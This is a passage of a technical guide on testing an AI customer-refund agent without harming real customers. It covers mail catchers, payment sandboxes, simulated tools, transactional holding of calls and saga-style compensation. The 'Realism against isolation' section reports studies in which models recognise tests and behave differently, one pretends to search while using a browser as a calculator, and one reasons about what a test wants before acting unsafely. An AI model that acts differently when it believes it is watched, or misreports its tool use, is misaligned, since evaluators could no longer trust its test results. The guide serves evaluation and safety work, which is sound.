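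Agents with different goals may also email strangers. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces a message in which a Claude agent wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10.

### Testing conversations that need replies

Some tests need a recipient who answers. For example, the refund agent may have to ask a customer which of two kettles was cracked and wait for the reply. Testers can provide that reply themselves instead of involving a real customer.

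The simpler method is a script that watches the catcher for a message to `request-17@customers.test` and puts a prepared answer in the agent's inbox. The answer should include the original message's identifier in its `In-Reply-To` header, so mail software shows the two as one conversation. Some catchers can also serve as the agent's inbox. ServBay describes Mailpit as a POP3 server, and POP3 is a standard way for mail programs to collect messages. Testers who use a catcher this way should make sure the agent sees only mail addressed to the shop, because the catcher also stores everything sent to customers.

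Scripts give every run the same replies, which makes results easy to compare, but they work badly when the agent asks something unexpected. When that is likely, a second language model can play the customer, using a short brief with the order number, the problem and the facts to reveal only if asked. The model may invent details or agree too readily, so testers should save its messages and read some of them before attributing a failure to the agent. They should also limit the number of replies, because the two models can keep exchanging thanks for a long time.

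Tests should also simulate replies to failed deliveries. A server can refuse a bad address immediately with `550`, or accept the message with `250 OK` and email a failure notice later. An agent that treats `250 OK` as proof of delivery may wrongly report that the customer knows about the refund. Klensin requires failure notices to have an empty return address so that one notice doesn't trigger another. Simulated notices should also have an empty return address.

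### Comparing 40 expected emails with 40 captured

The test should produce one email for each of the shop's 40 refund requests. Before the run, the testers list the address, order number and refund amount for each request. They also give every fictional customer a unique surname and street, so a simple search will find a leaked detail.

After the run, a program fetches the captured messages and first compares their number with the number of messages the agent tried to send, according to the log of its tool calls. If each message has one recipient, the results mean roughly this:

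| Send calls logged | Messages captured | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | The totals match, so check recipients and contents |
| 39 | 39 | The agent forgot a customer |
| 40 | 39 | A message failed or went somewhere else, so stop testing and find it |
| 40 | 41 | The software sent a message twice, or something other than the email tool sent one |

Matching totals don't show that the right people got the right messages. Suppose the agent sent the email for request 17 to the customer from request 23. The catcher still holds 40 messages, but two are addressed to the customer from request 23 and none to the customer from request 17. The program therefore has to check that each expected address appears exactly once in the envelopes and that no other address appears.

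The program then checks each message for the correct order number and amount. It doesn't compare whole messages, because the wording will vary from run to run. It also searches each message for the other 39 customers' surnames and streets. On request 17, this search would find the disclosed name and address, and only the testers would have seen them.

The agent's tool log doesn't cover mail sent from a browser or the command line, so testers should also check the network log for blocked connections and unexpected websites. Neither log shows a receipt that the payment company emails to a customer, because the company's own servers send it. To prevent these receipts, testers have to replace the payment service with a stand-in.

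## Replacing live services with sandbox APIs and simulations

A mail catcher stops the refund agent's messages from reaching customers, but the agent's refunds still move real money. Many payment services and other providers offer a sandbox API, a test version of their service that accepts the same requests without real consequences. (An API is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs.) If a provider doesn't offer one, testers have to write, record or simulate the service's replies themselves.

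### How a payment sandbox works

The payment company Stripe lets each business create up to five sandboxes, according to Stripe's *Test your integration*. Each sandbox has its own API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to Stripe. The key alone determines whether a request moves money. Stripe's *Testing use cases* warns that switching the Dashboard, Stripe's website, between a sandbox and the live account doesn't change what the business's code does. Programs using a sandbox key and programs using a live key can't access each other's payments.

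A sandbox accepts only test payment details. Stripe's *Testing* lists dozens of card numbers, many of which produce a particular failure on request:

| Test card | Result |
|---|---|
| 4242 4242 4242 4242 | The payment succeeds |
| 4000 0000 0000 9995 | The bank declines the payment for lack of funds |
| 4100 0000 0000 0019 | Stripe's fraud system blocks the payment |
| 4000 0000 0000 2685 | The payment succeeds, then the customer complains that the goods never arrived |
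| 4000 0000 0000 5126 | The payment succeeds, but a later refund fails after a few minutes |

Testers can therefore see how an agent handles rare problems without waiting for one to happen to a customer.

Some test modes cover much less of the live service. Twilio sends text messages and makes phone calls for other companies' software. Twilio's *Test Credentials* describes a separate login for testing. Twilio checks requests made with this login as the live service would, but charges nothing and contacts no real phone. The login supports only four kinds of request, including sending a text and buying a phone number, and Twilio refuses all others. Certain "magic" numbers produce preset results. For example, an attempt to buy +15005550000 always fails because the number is "unavailable".

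Twilio's test mode doesn't store messages either. It returns an identifier for each text, but Twilio's *Why aren't my test credentials working* explains that the identifier is fake and doesn't appear in the logs. The test mode also never reports whether a message arrived. An agent that sends a text and then checks on it will find nothing, and may reasonably send another. Twilio recommends a separate trial account for testing the whole process.

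### Four kinds of substitute

Besides the provider's sandbox, testers have three options. A mock is a small piece of code that returns replies the testers wrote in advance, such as "refund succeeded". Playback returns replies recorded earlier from the real service. A full simulated service is a working program that carries out each request and updates its own database.

| Substitute | Fidelity | Cost | Does it hold state across steps? |
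|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's sandbox | High for the format of requests and replies, lower for delays, limits and bank behaviour | Low | Stripe's does, Twilio's test credentials don't |
| Hand-written mock | Limited to the cases the testers thought of | Low for a few operations | Only if the testers program it to |
| Recorded responses | Exact for recorded requests, none for others | Low, but someone must first make the requests for real | No |
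| Full simulated service | Potentially high, for the behaviour its developers built | High, and it needs updating when the real service changes | Yes, and testers can reset it |

Keeping state in a simulated service matters more for agents than for most software, because an agent often checks its own work. After issuing a refund, it may check the payment's status. If a simple mock always returned "paid", the refund would appear to have failed.

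Playback has this problem too. Suppose the testers recorded a request for an order's refunds before any had been issued. If the agent makes that request before and after issuing a refund, it gets an empty list both times, even though the second list should include the refund.

An agent can also make a request that nobody recorded. Ordinary test software sends the same requests every time, so one recording covers them all. The refund agent might look up the customer first in one run and the payment first in another, or ask to refund $38 instead of $40. The playback software then has no recorded reply to give. If it returns an error, the agent reacts to a failure that the real service wouldn't have produced. If it returns the closest match, the agent may get another order's details. Some playback tools can instead forward an unrecorded request to the real service and save the reply. Testers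 must turn this option off, because the request could be a real refund to the wrong person.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in work at OpenAI that replayed past sessions with a new model to forecast how it would behave after release. Recorded tool replies helped, but were less useful when the new model took a substantially different path from the old one.

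A full simulation avoids these gaps if it is accurate. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked accuracy by reconstructing the state of a real service just before a recorded request, loading that state into the simulation, and comparing the simulation's reply with the real one. Without the matching state, a simulation might fail the comparison only because it lacked the right customer record. The paper's weaker baseline simulation returned generic error messages where the real service gave specific codes. The shop's testers could compare a simulated payment service with Stripe's sandbox in the same way, without risking real money.

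Building a simulation by hand takes a lot of work. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) describes software that reduces this work by converting real MCP servers into offline Python functions, which it repeatedly tests and corrects.

### Resettable worlds in agent benchmarks

Researchers who compare agents need to start every run from the same state, so several public benchmarks include a complete simulated environment. AgentDojo, the source of the recorded attacks that Waghmare and Sufi replayed, has a simulated office, bank, travel agency and Slack workspace. τ²-bench simulates airline, retail and telecom customer service, with a language model playing the customer. AppWorld, which Trivedi and colleagues introduced in 2024, has nine everyday apps, such as email and payments, filled with the activities of about 100 fictional people.

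All three store the world's state as data that the benchmark can reload before each run. After the run, a program inspects the final state. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, for example, the program makes the correct changes to a fresh copy of the database and checks whether the agent's copy matches, so the agent can look things up in any order as long as the final records are right.

AppWorld also checks for collateral damage, meaning changes that the task didn't call for. The refund test needs this check because, on request 17, a program that checked only for a new $40 refund would find one and pass the run. The program would also have to check that no other order had changed.

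A final-state check can miss actions that the agent later reverses or that leave no trace in the records, such as reading another customer's file. To catch these, testers also have to check the log of tool calls. The simulated worlds are also limited to what their developers put in. *Gecko* (2026), which presents a more general simulator, describes τ²-bench and similar tools as precise for their designed uses but hard to extend to others. The shop could use τ²-bench's method, but would have to supply its own orders, refund policy and payment rules.

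### Tools simulated by a language model

A language model can simulate a service that nobody has programmed. It reads a description of the tool and the agent's request, then writes a plausible reply. Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach to agent safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu, which used GPT-4 to simulate tools ranging from email to banking. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that ToolEmu has 311 tools and 144 test cases, and that it takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox.

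ToolEmu's users give the agent harmless instructions that leave out something important. As *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains, the simulator can then create situations where a careless assumption would do damage. For the shop, it might create two customers with the same name to test whether the agent asks which one needs a refund.

Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures that ToolEmu identified to be realistic, so nearly a third were false alarms. *AgentGuard* (2025) objects that some of the simulated tools don't exist and that people voted on the results instead of reproducing them with real tools. These are good reasons not to report a ToolEmu failure rate as a measurement of an agent's real behaviour. But the method needs few resources and can suggest dangerous situations that the testers hadn't listed, which they can then try in a more realistic environment.

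*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can accurately track a simulated service's data. Each of the seven models received the service's current state, a tool's code and one call to that tool, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The models got the data right for at least 99% of the 100 calls that changed nothing, but succeeded on only 10% to 23% of the 300 calls that changed something.

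The models were right in 36% to 72% of cases with one change, but none was right in more than 4% of cases with five. The agent often had no way to notice the errors, because on calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave a correct reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. In the refund test, such a simulator might confirm a $40 refund but fail to record it, then accept a second refund for the same order. Stripe would refuse the second refund, because the refunds on a payment can't total more than the payment.

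The test was strict because all the data had to match, including timestamps that no model could predict without running the code. The main results also come from models with their reasoning mode switched off. *SynthTools* (2025) reports a much better result, with a simulator giving the correct output on 151 of 161 calls to 20 tools with fixed rules. However, that evaluation focused on the tools' responses, and Liu and colleagues found that responses don't reliably indicate whether the stored data is right.

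The safest approach is to keep records in ordinary code and use a language model only for replies that need natural wording. *ParaAgent* (2026) does this in part. Its simulator checks each request against fixed rules, returns a stored reply if it has one, and otherwise calls a language model. It stores the model's reply for reuse, which keeps replies to repeated requests consistent but also preserves any mistakes.

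Williams and colleagues combined several of these methods in a simulator for coding agents. The simulator could use the original session and a database of past tool replies, run commands in a copy of the project, and query read-only network services. Another model compared each simulated session with a real one and tried to identify the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them; 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. With all the aids, the sessions looked realistic to that model, but individual replies could still have been wrong.

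### How a sandbox can leak or mislead

The most direct way for a test to reach the live service is through a live key in the test configuration. Test card numbers don't prevent this in a refund test, because a refund request uses the identifier of an earlier payment instead of a card number. If the testers copied the orders database from the live shop and someone left the live key in place, all 40 refunds would be real.

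Stripe's live secret keys start with `sk_live_` and its test keys with `sk_test_`, so the testers can block the test software from starting with a live key. They should also replace every payment identifier in the copied database with one from the sandbox. A live key can't reach sandbox payments, so even if the key check fails, the refunds will produce errors.

People may also handle sandbox keys less carefully. Stripe shows a live secret key only once but lets users display a sandbox's secret key at any time. An agent that can open the Dashboard could find the sandbox key and perhaps switch to the live account. The refund agent needs only its refund tool, so the testers shouldn't give it a Dashboard login.

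Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with the live account, so changing one of them in test mode can affect real customers. The newer sandboxes have separate settings, which makes them the better choice for an agent.

A payment sandbox can send notifications to real people even though it moves no real money. Stripe doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default, so simulated refunds don't trigger automatic receipts. But someone using the Dashboard can still manually send an invoice or receipt to the address on the customer's record. Payment services also send automatic messages to the shop's own software when a refund changes status. If testers direct these messages to the live shop's software, it might respond to a simulated refund by emailing a real customer.

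Other differences distort the results without harming anyone:

- **Limits.** Stripe accepts 25 requests per second in a sandbox and 100 in live use, according to Stripe's *Rate limits*. Many agents working at once could hit the lower limit, and testers might blame the agents for the errors.
- **Delays.** Live charges go through a payment gateway, which a sandbox only imitates, so response times differ. An agent that never has to wait in the sandbox might lose patience in live use and try again.
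- **Fraud and identity checks.** Stripe's identity product performs no checks in a sandbox. A test card can imitate a blocked payment, but it can't show whether the live fraud system would block a particular customer.

Other providers give similar warnings. Modern Treasury's *Rate Limits* attributes the differences in its payment service to "mocking and 'sandbox' magic".

Restoring the shop's database doesn't reset the sandbox either, because Stripe stores the sandbox's payment records. If the agent refunds a payment in the first run, the payment is still refunded in the second, so another attempt to refund it will fail. Stripe can delete all the test data in a sandbox, but nobody can undo the deletion, and the sandbox is unavailable while it runs. Creating new payments for each run is simpler.

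### Forty refunds in a payment sandbox

For three runs of the refund test, the testers create 120 sandbox payments, 40 for each run, and add their IDs to the matching copies of the orders database. The agent's refund tool uses the sandbox key. When the agent refunds the cracked kettle, Stripe records a $40 refund and returns the status `succeeded`, but nobody receives any money. After each run, the testers compare the list of refunds with the 40 they expected. For request 17, they would find that the agent had refunded the wrong payment and not the right one.

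Suppose one of these customers has closed the account behind their card. With an ordinary test card, the refund succeeds immediately and its status never changes. The agent marks the order as refunded and emails the customer that the money is on its way, and the run passes every check.

The same refund could fail in live use. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* explains that the card issuer usually credits a replacement card or finds another way to pay the customer. In rare cases the issuer can't, and the money goes back to the shop's Stripe balance. This return can take up to 30 days. By then the agent has long since finished, the order is marked "refunded", and the customer has been told by email to expect money that never came.

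The testers can reproduce this with the test card ending in 5126. The refund starts as `succeeded`, then changes to `failed` after a few minutes, and Stripe sends the shop's software a `refund.failed` message. They might use this card for two of the 40 requests and the card ending in 7726 for two others. Refunds to the second card start as `pending` and succeed later. The run has to stay open long enough for these changes to arrive. The testers also have to decide who should respond to a failed refund. If the shop's software doesn't pass the message to the agent or a member of staff, the customer won't get the money, however well the agent works.

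In live use, Stripe holds a card refund as pending if the shop's balance is too low to cover it, and the refund fails if the balance is still too low after 45 days. Pending refunds in Stripe's sandbox don't expire, so the testers would have to imitate this failure with a mock.

The sandbox can also make a mistake look easier to correct than it would be in live use. Stripe lets a person cancel a sandbox card refund through the Dashboard for 30 minutes, so testers who noticed the error on request 17 after ten minutes could still cancel the refund. In live use, the cancellation period is "short but nonspecific", so ten minutes might be too late.

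### Realism against isolation

Some evaluators accept live access because they want to know what an agent can do. AISI gave its agents open internet access in July 2026 so that they could download tools and work under conditions similar to those a capable human attacker would have. A sealed environment might have made the agents look weaker than they were. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as the models improved.

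An unrealistic environment can also distort estimates of how often an agent misbehaves. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the live one. They also argue for isolation, because an unreleased model that acts on live systems can cause the harm the test was meant to predict.

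An agent may behave differently in isolation if it detects that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own earlier sessions. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test runs as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Its reasoning relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When the researchers built tests from real conversations instead, the model labelled them as tests about as often as it did real conversations. Testers may therefore be able to remove many of the clues without connecting the agent to live systems.

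Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what an agent does. The evidence on that is mixed:

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Abdelnabi and Salem, who altered models' internal awareness of being tested. Behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models.
- Schoen and colleagues (2025) edited models' written reasoning. As *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises their results, reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and removing it can increase them.
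- *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control a simulated robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The researchers still found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a test, decided that the test probably wanted it to pour the liquid anyway, and poured.

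The edited-reasoning experiment is stronger evidence than the robot comparison, because an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. Together, the studies suggest that good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence of good behaviour in live use. Testers can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the effect differs between models. An agent can also mistake a real system for a simulated one, which is far more dangerous.

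Some suspicion by the agent that it is being tested may be unavoidable. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that models probably don't yet perform many dangerous tasks in real use, so the task itself is a clue. Refunds are an ordinary job for an agent, so they are easier to simulate convincingly. The main clues would be the customers' `.test` addresses and the field `livemode: false` in Stripe's payment records. The refund tool can remove that field before the agent sees it. The testers can also register an ordinary-looking domain for the customers' addresses, so that any escaped email reaches the testers.

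AISI now plans to combine realism with tighter network controls, and requires a positive reason for internet access. For instance, if agents need the internet only to download tools, testers can provide local copies. They should then check that the agent can still complete the task, because AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules.

The shop can use the sandbox to learn most of what it wants to know, such as whether the agent picks the right order and amount. It therefore has little to gain from live payments at this stage. It can't rehearse live with its staff's cards, because Stripe's terms prohibit testing in live mode with real payment details. To find out how the agent copes with real banks, the shop would have to let the agent handle real refunds, with some way to stop or correct the wrong ones.

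## Delaying or compensating for actions on live services

When a test involves live payments, testers can hold each refund until somebody has checked it, or let it go through and have an offsetting action ready. Most live tests need both methods, because some calls can't be delayed and some effects can't be offset.

### Holding calls until the whole task has been checked

Software can delay an agent's calls by recording each one as an intention, such as "refund $40 for request 17", without sending it. When the agent has finished, a checker reviews all the intentions together and either releases or discards them.

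Checking the whole task can catch problems that checking each call separately would miss. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates a website failure. It reads log files that happen to contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and drafts a Slack message to the engineers on call. Reading logs and messaging colleagues are both routine, so a reviewer who saw one call at a time would probably approve each one. But the key may be copied from the logs into the summary, and from there to Slack.

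Their system, Cordon, sits between the agent and its tools and treats each task as one transaction with three phases:

1. **Prepare.** Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a separate view of the files, called the shadow state. The agent sees its own edits when it reads a file back, but nobody else does. Messages and other calls to outside services go into an outbox, which stores each call's destination and content and the earlier results that the agent used to write it.
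2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the task against a set of rules. For example, nothing derived from a secret may go to an unauthorised destination, and text from an untrusted source can't justify a change to sensitive settings. If a person has to approve something, the approval covers one action, one destination and a limited time.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the task passes, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and sends the approved calls. If it fails, Cordon discards the changes and cancels the calls.

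A crash during the last phase brings back the output commit problem, because Cordon may be unable to determine whether a call went out. It keeps unsent calls in the outbox and resends a dispatched call only if there is evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Without that evidence, it marks the dispatched call for someone to investigate.

Chen, Dong and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks built around five risks, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful action in all 45 tasks. Cordon stopped it in time in every task, while the researchers' versions of existing defences, such as sandbox rules and output filters, stopped it in 14, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26.

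The researchers designed these tasks around the kinds of harm that Cordon's rules cover, so the result doesn't show how Cordon would handle a mistake that no rule covers. For example, a refund to the wrong customer contains no secret and goes through a service the agent is allowed to use, so Cordon would need an extra rule that compares the refund with the customer's request.

Holding calls added little time in these tests. The average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when every approval request was granted, with one approval per task. When risky tasks were rejected instead, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because those tasks ended early. Judging by these figures, the wait was only about 12 seconds per approval, and a person reading a customer's request will probably need longer. If each approval took a minute, one approval per run would add up to two hours over the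 shop's 120 runs.

Cordon also undid local changes more completely than Git. In 15 trials of a failed step, it restored the files in about four milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials, but it didn't restore changed file permissions.

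All of this depends on the calls going through Cordon. Cordon blocks tools it can't interpret or records them as outside its control, so testers should remove any other route to a live service before relying on it.

### When the agent needs a real answer

Delay works well for a final email, because the agent needs nothing back. A refund is harder to delay, because the payment service returns either a reference number that the agent may need to quote to the customer or an error that should change what the agent does next. The agent gets no such response while the software is holding the refund.

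Chen, Dong and colleagues don't explain what reply Cordon gives the agent in this situation, so the shop's testers would have to choose one themselves. They report that Cordon didn't reduce success on two sets of harmless tasks. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Simulated services are a weak test of this problem, though.

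The simplest reply is an accurate placeholder, such as "refund queued, reference to follow". The software inserts the real reference into the email when it releases both calls. If the refund fails, the software discards the email. However, the agent never sees the failure, so the test can't show how it would respond.

In a dry run, the service checks whether an agent's call would succeed but does not carry it out. *GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Amazon's cloud service and Kubernetes, a system for managing cloud software, already offer dry runs, and suggests that other services should let users preview an agent's changes in the same way. A successful dry run does not guarantee that the real call will succeed, because the account may change in between.

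The testers can also split the task. The agent stops after requesting the refund, a checker releases that one call, and the agent continues once it receives the real reply. This is the most realistic choice, but the checker has to approve the refund before seeing the email that goes with it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that holds any effect that can wait. It sends reversible calls to outside services immediately and compensates for them if the task is abandoned, but holds irreversible calls until the task commits. For example, it could book a hotel room with free cancellation at once and get a real confirmation number, while the email to the guest waits. This protects against an irreversible action only if somebody has classified it correctly.

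### Sagas

When some calls go out before the task is finished, testers need an orderly way to offset them. The standard method comes from Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987). *Sagas* addresses databases in which a few very long transactions hold on to data and delay the short ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction commits as soon as it finishes, and other programs can work between the steps. The database guarantees that either every step completes or further transactions compensate for the completed steps.

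Call the steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and their compensations *C*₁ to *C*ₙ. If every step works, the saga is simply

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

If step *j* fails, it leaves nothing behind, because it is an ordinary transaction. The software then compensates for the earlier steps, starting with the latest:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensations run in reverse because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If an agent opens a customer account and then places an order in it, the software has to cancel the order before it closes the account.

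Any step without a compensation should come last. For example, if a saga has five steps, each with a 2% chance of failing, and the first sends an email, there is a 7.8% chance (1 − 0.98⁴) that a later step will fail after the email has gone. Sending the email last removes this risk.

When two steps have no good compensation, the one more likely to fail should go first, and the second should be one the software can safely retry until it works. A refund should therefore come before the email announcing it.

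### Finding the compensating action

The designers of an ordinary saga know its steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so the software has to find a compensation for whatever the agent did.

GoEx, an early system of this kind for language models, first looks for an undo call in a table of known pairs. If there is none, it can ask a model to write one, and it records whether that call worked so that later tasks can use the result. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model "be wrong at most once", but even one mistake is too many if it is a payment to a stranger. An undo call that worked with one set of details may also fail with another. For example, the call that deletes a sent Slack message may also need the number of messages to remove.

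For changes to databases and files, GoEx can test the undo call first. It runs the action and the undo in a container, on a copy of the files or a small mock database, and compares the result with the starting state. This should expose obvious mistakes, but the model writes both the test and the undo, so the same wrong assumption may affect both. Patil and colleagues present a design and do not report how often its undo calls work. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

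*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a system that plans the whole task before the agent starts, pairs each step with a compensation and records which steps depend on which. In one scenario, a traffic alert arrives while guests are travelling to a wedding, and the system uses the recorded dependencies to find which parts of one guest's journey, such as stops at a gift shop and a tailor, it must change or cancel. Separate agents check the work, each given only a small part of the context, because Chang and Geng don't trust a model to find its own errors.

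The third approach is to let the agent work normally and keep a log. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built mainly at the software company WSO2. RAC logs each tool call before making it and adds the result afterwards. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault seems temporary, then looks for an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC compensates for every completed call in reverse order and reports those steps to the agent.

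RAC looks for each compensation in the developer's settings, then in the tool's MCP description, and finally by asking a language model. A new MCP field can list `cancel_flight` as the compensation for `book_flight`, for example. RAC also needs the right details, such as the confirmation number that the booking returned. WSO2 recommends taking the pairs from MCP and using a model only to match the details. This division seems sensible because a tool's developers should know how to cancel its actions.

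Perera and colleagues compared these methods on three problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. They ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Machines fail temporarily | Machines fail permanently | Third of three flight bookings fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ordinary agent told how to recover | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
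| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| RAC | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

In the flight problem, the agent had to book flights for three people and cancel the first two when the third booking failed. This is a simple saga, but RAC succeeded only twice. It also averaged 15 compensating actions per run, although two cancellations would have been enough. On a live airline site, each unnecessary booking and cancellation could incur a fee.

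When the researchers switched to the more capable GPT-5.4, all four methods failed the flight problem in all three runs. Three runs are too few to conclude that the stronger model is worse, but the results give no reason to expect a better model to solve the problem.

SagaLLM struggled mainly because unexpected failures made it plan again from the start. In one run without limits, it used five million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. The comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM, because Perera and colleagues designed the three problems themselves and had to repair parts of SagaLLM's published code, which they couldn't get to work.

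### Deciding when to compensate

RAC starts compensating when something reports an error. WSO2's *Can We Use Log-Based Recovery to Achieve Dependable Agent Executions?* acknowledges that RAC can't help when the agent gives a wrong answer without an error, unless another check detects the mistake. This is a serious gap for testers, since every call on request 17 succeeded and no error would have triggered RAC.

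*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a database paper from decades ago, describes the same situation. Its transactions "committed erroneously" appeared correct within the system until somebody learned something from outside it. The shop's database can't detect that the kettle belonged to a different customer, so somebody has to compare the refund with the request.

When testers discover a mistake late, they also need to know which other actions relied on it. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking each external effect to the records that led to it. If the testers find that one customer's record was wrong, they can then list the refunds and emails that used it instead of rechecking all 40.

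Compensation can also depend on a measurement of the system's health. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair failures in cloud services. Before a repair, the software records the system's state and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service promises and failed machines, each with its own weight. A complete crash has infinite severity. After the repair, it calculates the score again:

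- If the severity is the same or lower, the repair stays.
- If it is higher, an undo agent reverses the steps in order, latest first.

The rule depends only on the final severity score, because a good repair may make things worse for a while. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the repair is kept. In another, a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

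Chen, Pan and colleagues repeat this argument for each repair to prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that a repair contains a limited number of commands (20 in their tests), and that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make the last assumption more realistic, STRATUS blocks actions it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

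Undo limited damage and also helped the agents succeed. With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 simulated cloud failures. It solved two when allowed only one attempt, and three when it could retry without first undoing the failed attempt, because a failed repair often left the system in a state from which the next attempt couldn't recover. But STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the next best agent, which solved six.

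On a second benchmark, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but its agents had an unrealistic advantage. In eight problems, the simulated fault disappeared when the agents restarted the affected program. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud software, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

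A refund test would need a different score. A wrong refund triggers no alert and breaks no machine, so STRATUS's rule would not reverse it. The shop could instead count the customers whose refund doesn't match their request, and compensate whenever that number rises. The assumption that actions can be undone exactly would still fail for payments and emails.

### How compensation fails

A compensation is another call to a live service, so it can fail too. If five compensations each work 99% of the time and fail independently, all five will work about 95% of the time (0.99⁵). With 20 compensations, this drops to about 82%. The true rates may be lower, because the outage that stopped the original task may also stop the compensations.

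Software should save its progress, retry failed compensations with the same idempotency key, and alert a person if they keep failing. In the procedure Perera and colleagues published, RAC stops at the first compensation that fails, reports the error, and leaves any earlier steps in place until somebody deals with them.

RAC also assumes that a tool has no lasting effect if it can't find a compensation for it. The developers chose this because many harmless tools, such as one that prints a line of text, have no opposite, and stopping for each of them would make the agent useless. But an email tool has no opposite either, so RAC could finish a rollback with the email still in the customer's inbox. Testers should instead assume that a live tool has a lasting effect if no compensation is found, as Waghmare and Sufi do by rating unrecognised calls R4.

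A saga is designed to make each step visible when it commits, so other people may act on a step before the software compensates for it. A customer might spend the $40 or a warehouse might send a replacement kettle, and restoring an old copy of the database would not undo either action. Temporal's *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas* advises developers to choose each compensation to suit the situation.

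A compensation can work as designed and still leave a loss. Cancelling a flight usually incurs a fee, which RAC doesn't account for. WSO2 suggests treating an irreversible action with a small impact as one that can be compensated, for example by giving the customer credit. If the impact is large, it advises requiring human approval or not using an agent at all.

### Checking before or undoing after

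Patil and colleagues argue that a result is often easier to judge than a proposed action. Someone who can't follow generated code may still see that it deleted the wrong file. Undoing actions afterwards also lets the agent work at full speed and receive real replies.

They acknowledge that checking the process is better for some work, such as an audit report, and that some actions can't be undone. For those actions, they propose restricting the agent's permissions to limit the possible damage. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. Checking an action before it runs is more clearly the better choice when the action discloses information or when compensating for it would depend on a stranger's help.

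Kang and colleagues made a rough direct comparison of the two approaches. They tested POLAR, which looks for a way to undo each call before allowing it, against a simplified saga method based on a list of compensations. POLAR had the higher average task score in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task type, though often by less than the margin of error. In ten of the 18, the agent with no protection scored higher than both, so either method can interfere with useful work.

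Unlike ordinary users, testers know the right answer in advance. The shop's testers have already listed the 40 correct refunds, so a short program can compare each proposed refund with the list before releasing it. This removes most of the difficulty that Patil and colleagues see in checking actions beforehand. It also avoids the problem of POLAR blocking legitimate refunds.

The program should end the run when it blocks a refund. If it instead explained the problem and let the agent try again, the test would measure the agent's performance with a checker that it won't have in normal use. Testers should still prepare a compensating action for each step, in case the list contains a mistake or a released call fails.

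### A refund that fails at step 3

For the live test, the testers arrange each refund as a saga with four steps:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₁ | Change the order from "paid" to "refund pending" | *C*₁: change it back to "paid", but only if it still reads "refund pending" |
| *T*₂ | Add a line to the refund log | *C*₂: add a second line that cancels the first |
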